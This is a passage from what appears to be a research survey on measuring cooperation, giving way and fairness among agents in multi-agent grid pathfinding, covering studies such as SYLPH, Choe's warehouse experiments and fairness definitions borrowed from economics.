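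The remaining difficulty is to establish that the second agent couldn't have advanced anyway. *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation* (Asano, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing what a robot does with what it would have done if no robot had stopped. The robots move continuously instead of from cell to cell. A trained value function estimates how good each action is for a robot travelling alone, and the difference between the two estimates is the improvement that the stopping made possible. The researchers use this difference to reward robots for stopping, and do not report it as a score. On a grid, one could replay a timestep with the giver taking its shortest path and check whether the other agent's move is then blocked.

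No published benchmark for grid pathfinding seems to count detours that let another agent advance. The nearest work is by He, Duhan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, whose policy SYLPH makes an agent's willingness to give way explicit. Each agent looks for the agent whose shortest path conflicts most with its own, meaning that the two paths share cells but cross them in different directions. It then chooses an angle Z between 0° and 45° towards this partner, and its reward for moving becomes

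cos Z × own reward + sin Z × partner's reward

At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, and at 45° it gives its own reward and the other agent's equal weight. If two agents collide, the one with the larger angle receives the penalty, which gives it a reason to make way.

He and colleagues tested SYLPH with two agents that have to change places, as in the corridor example. In 80% of the problems the corridor had two recesses, and in the other 20% the map was I-shaped. SYLPH got both agents to their goals, while a version of PRIMAL without such angles reached about 1.7 goals out of 2. He and colleagues conclude that PRIMAL solved the corridors with recesses but got only one agent to its goal on the I-shaped maps. That would average 1.8 goals, so PRIMAL may also have failed in a few of the corridors. Even so, agents trained on their own rewards mostly learned to use the recesses, which fits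 the earlier point that giving way in a corridor can serve an agent's own interest.

The angle records how much weight an agent puts on its partner's reward. An agent with a large angle may still fail to move aside, and one with an angle of zero may move aside to save itself time. Checking whether the angles predict who gives way would require counting how often each agent moves aside.

Agents can also depend on each other's messages. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* tests ways of finding the communication links that matter most to a trained team, including teams of three to five agents moving through a narrow passage. One of its measures removes the links identified as important and records how much the agents' decisions change. This can show whose message influenced a move, but not whether the move helped anyone. Removing links without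 retraining the agents can also distort the result.

### Head-on traffic in narrow passages

Choe's warehouse study with 400 agents is one of the few grid experiments that measure behaviour between agents as well as throughput. The policy version that looked four moves ahead instead of one had 9% higher throughput, and fewer of its agents turned back in the narrow passages. Choe also measured how often neighbouring agents in the map's 172 passages preferred to move towards each other.

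Choe measured head-on requests between two neighbouring agents in a passage by multiplying the probabilities that each agent prefers the other's cell. If both probabilities are 50%, the product is 25%. The average over the passages fell from 7.16% to 4.34% with the longer view.

The head-on measure is based on the agents' route preferences before the allocation step adjusts them, so it doesn't count collisions or blocked moves. Turning back isn't always a failure, because some goals lie inside the passages and an agent that reaches one may have good reason to return. The effect also depends on traffic. With 200 agents, head-on requests fell by only 5.9% and throughput rose by 2.9%.

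Choe also gave both versions the same 1,152 traffic situations, taken from the runs of both. Head-on requests were then 5.69% with one move and 5.36% with four, and the results of the training runs overlapped. The two versions therefore behave almost alike in the same traffic, and most of the gap arises because the version with the longer view creates traffic in which agents meet head-on less often.

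### Totals hide who pays

Suppose 20 agents complete 500 goals in 256 timesteps. Throughput is 500/256, or 1.95, however they share the goals.

| | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Goals per agent | 25 each | 45 for ten agents, 5 for the other ten |
| Throughput | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Fewest goals by any agent | 25 | 5 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0 | 0.8 |

Half the team in the second column is close to starvation, where an agent makes little or no progress while others continue. In a warehouse, some orders may then never leave the shelf. Unequal results can also arise simply because some agents receive distant goals.

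For the 10,000-agent runs, Choe separated these causes by using the number of goals each agent could have completed alone as its upper limit. The table compares the spread of goals actually completed with the spread of these limits, both measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Map | Spread of goals completed | Spread of upper limits | Agents that completed no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
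| Warehouse | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sorting centre | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Berlin | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.63% |
| Paris | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.34% |

In the warehouse and the sorting centre, chance differences in the goals account for the spread in how many goals each agent completes. In the two cities the spread is more than twice what the goals would produce, and on Berlin about 63 of the 10,000 agents complete no goals in 2,500 timesteps. Most of these agents kept moving without arriving (their median longest stop was 32 timesteps), so a search for motionless agents would miss them. Had they all completed the average of 8.2 goals, throughput would have risen by only about 0.6%. Choe's training reward has no fairness term, so training did little to encourage the policy to help them.

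Asano and colleagues measure fairness by the variance of the agents' delays. Their method includes a stopping rule based on a "patience" score, which records how much a robot has already lost by cooperating. The rule tends to stop robots that have lost less. With eight robots and 25 obstacles, the variance was 5.6 with the rule and 13.3 without it, while the makespan (22.2 and 22.3) and mean delay (1.25 and 1.26) were almost the same. With 16 robots on the same kind of map, the rule did not help, and the variance was 22.0 with it and 20.9 without. These averages cover only successful runs, in which every robot arrived without a crash.

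In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026) adapt three definitions of fairness from economics to grids and similar graphs. Each definition is based on an agent's welfare, which is the value of arriving minus the cost of the journey.

- Envy-freeness requires any two agents' welfare to differ by at most a chosen amount ε.
- Max-min fairness makes the lowest welfare as high as possible.
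- Proportional fairness requires that no other plan raise the sum of the agents' percentage changes in welfare above zero.

If arriving in the corridor is worth 10 units and each timestep subtracts 1, the best plans give the agents 5 and 4 units. Both plans are max-min fair, and both are envy-free if ε is 1. Neither is proportionally fair, because swapping the agents' roles in either plan lowers one agent's payoff by 20% and raises the other's by 25%. Any slower plan also fails the test when compared with one of these two, so a planner that required proportional fairness would reject every plan for this corridor.

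Welfare is also a questionable basis for envy-freeness. An agent with a journey of 30 timesteps is worse off than one with a journey of 3, even if they never meet. Apart from tolerating a large ε, the only remedy is to slow down the second agent. Delay avoids this problem because it is measured against each agent's own shortest path.

Two agents can have equal delays even when only one of them gives way. Suppose A and B shuttle between the ends of the corridor and B uses the bay every time. Both complete one goal every six timesteps, so their goal counts and delays are equal. But B makes six moves per goal, while A makes four and waits for two timesteps. Counting moves into the bay would show that B makes every detour.

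### Unfamiliar partners

Learned policies for pathfinding usually give every agent a copy of the same network, as He and colleagues point out. A team of copies can rely on a convention that nobody outside the team shares. For example, when A travels east and B west, one policy may have learned that the eastbound agent uses the bay, and another that the westbound agent does.

| A's convention | B's convention | Result |
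|---|---|---|
| Eastbound uses the bay | Eastbound uses the bay | A steps aside and both arrive |
| Westbound uses the bay | Westbound uses the bay | B steps aside and both arrive |
| Eastbound uses the bay | Westbound uses the bay | Both want the bay and compete for cell 3 |
| Westbound uses the bay | Eastbound uses the bay | Neither steps aside |

Each policy succeeds 100% of the time when teamed with copies of itself. In the mixed teams, at least one agent has to abandon its convention before both can reach their goals. POGEMA's scores come from teams that run a single method, so they can't measure this.

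In the Overcooked experiments, Biswas and colleagues paired the trained agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter in the optional layout. COLE's team had 0.60 constructive dependences per run, but would have had 4.43 if COLE had fully done its part. HSP and FCP took up none of the scripted cook's offers and earned no reward, although HSP earned 120 points in the same layout when paired with a copy of itself.

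A similar test on a grid could replace half of a team with agents that run another policy. Adding agents with a weaker policy would lower the success rate even if the two policies worked well together, so the test should use only problems that each policy solves when every agent runs it. Any drop in the success rate then comes from mixing the policies.

### More giving way is not always better

A high count of these moves may reflect poor planning, because a good plan can avoid the conflicts that make giving way necessary. If the corridor had a second lane and each direction kept to its own, no agent would need to give way. Two results support this objection. Choe's better version met less head-on traffic, and the task assignment in GRAND raised throughput while reducing conflicts.

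More dependence does not necessarily help the team. When Biswas and colleagues retrained three of their methods with an extra reward for constructive dependences, the number of dependences rose during training, but the reward for soups stayed about the same. In training, Asano and colleagues penalize a robot for stopping, and the penalty grows with how much it has already waited, because otherwise the robots might stop too often and slow everyone down.

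Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, suggest a way to make such measures more specific. They study teams of language models and argue that a team can succeed through individual effort or fail despite partly effective cooperation. They therefore define in advance the cooperation each task requires, through constraints on timing, position, participation and prerequisites. In the corridor, the constraint would be that one agent stands in the bay while the other passes through cell 3. A run can then fail because neither agent entered the bay, or because one did but the other didn't move when the way was clear.

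For larger grids, the same idea suggests two separate measures. The first is the number of meetings in which one agent must give way to another, and lower is better. The second is the share of these meetings that end with both agents on their way, and higher is better. Two agents in separate lanes have no meetings. In the corridor, the best plan has one meeting and resolves it, while two agents that push for cell 3 until time runs out have one meeting and never resolve it.
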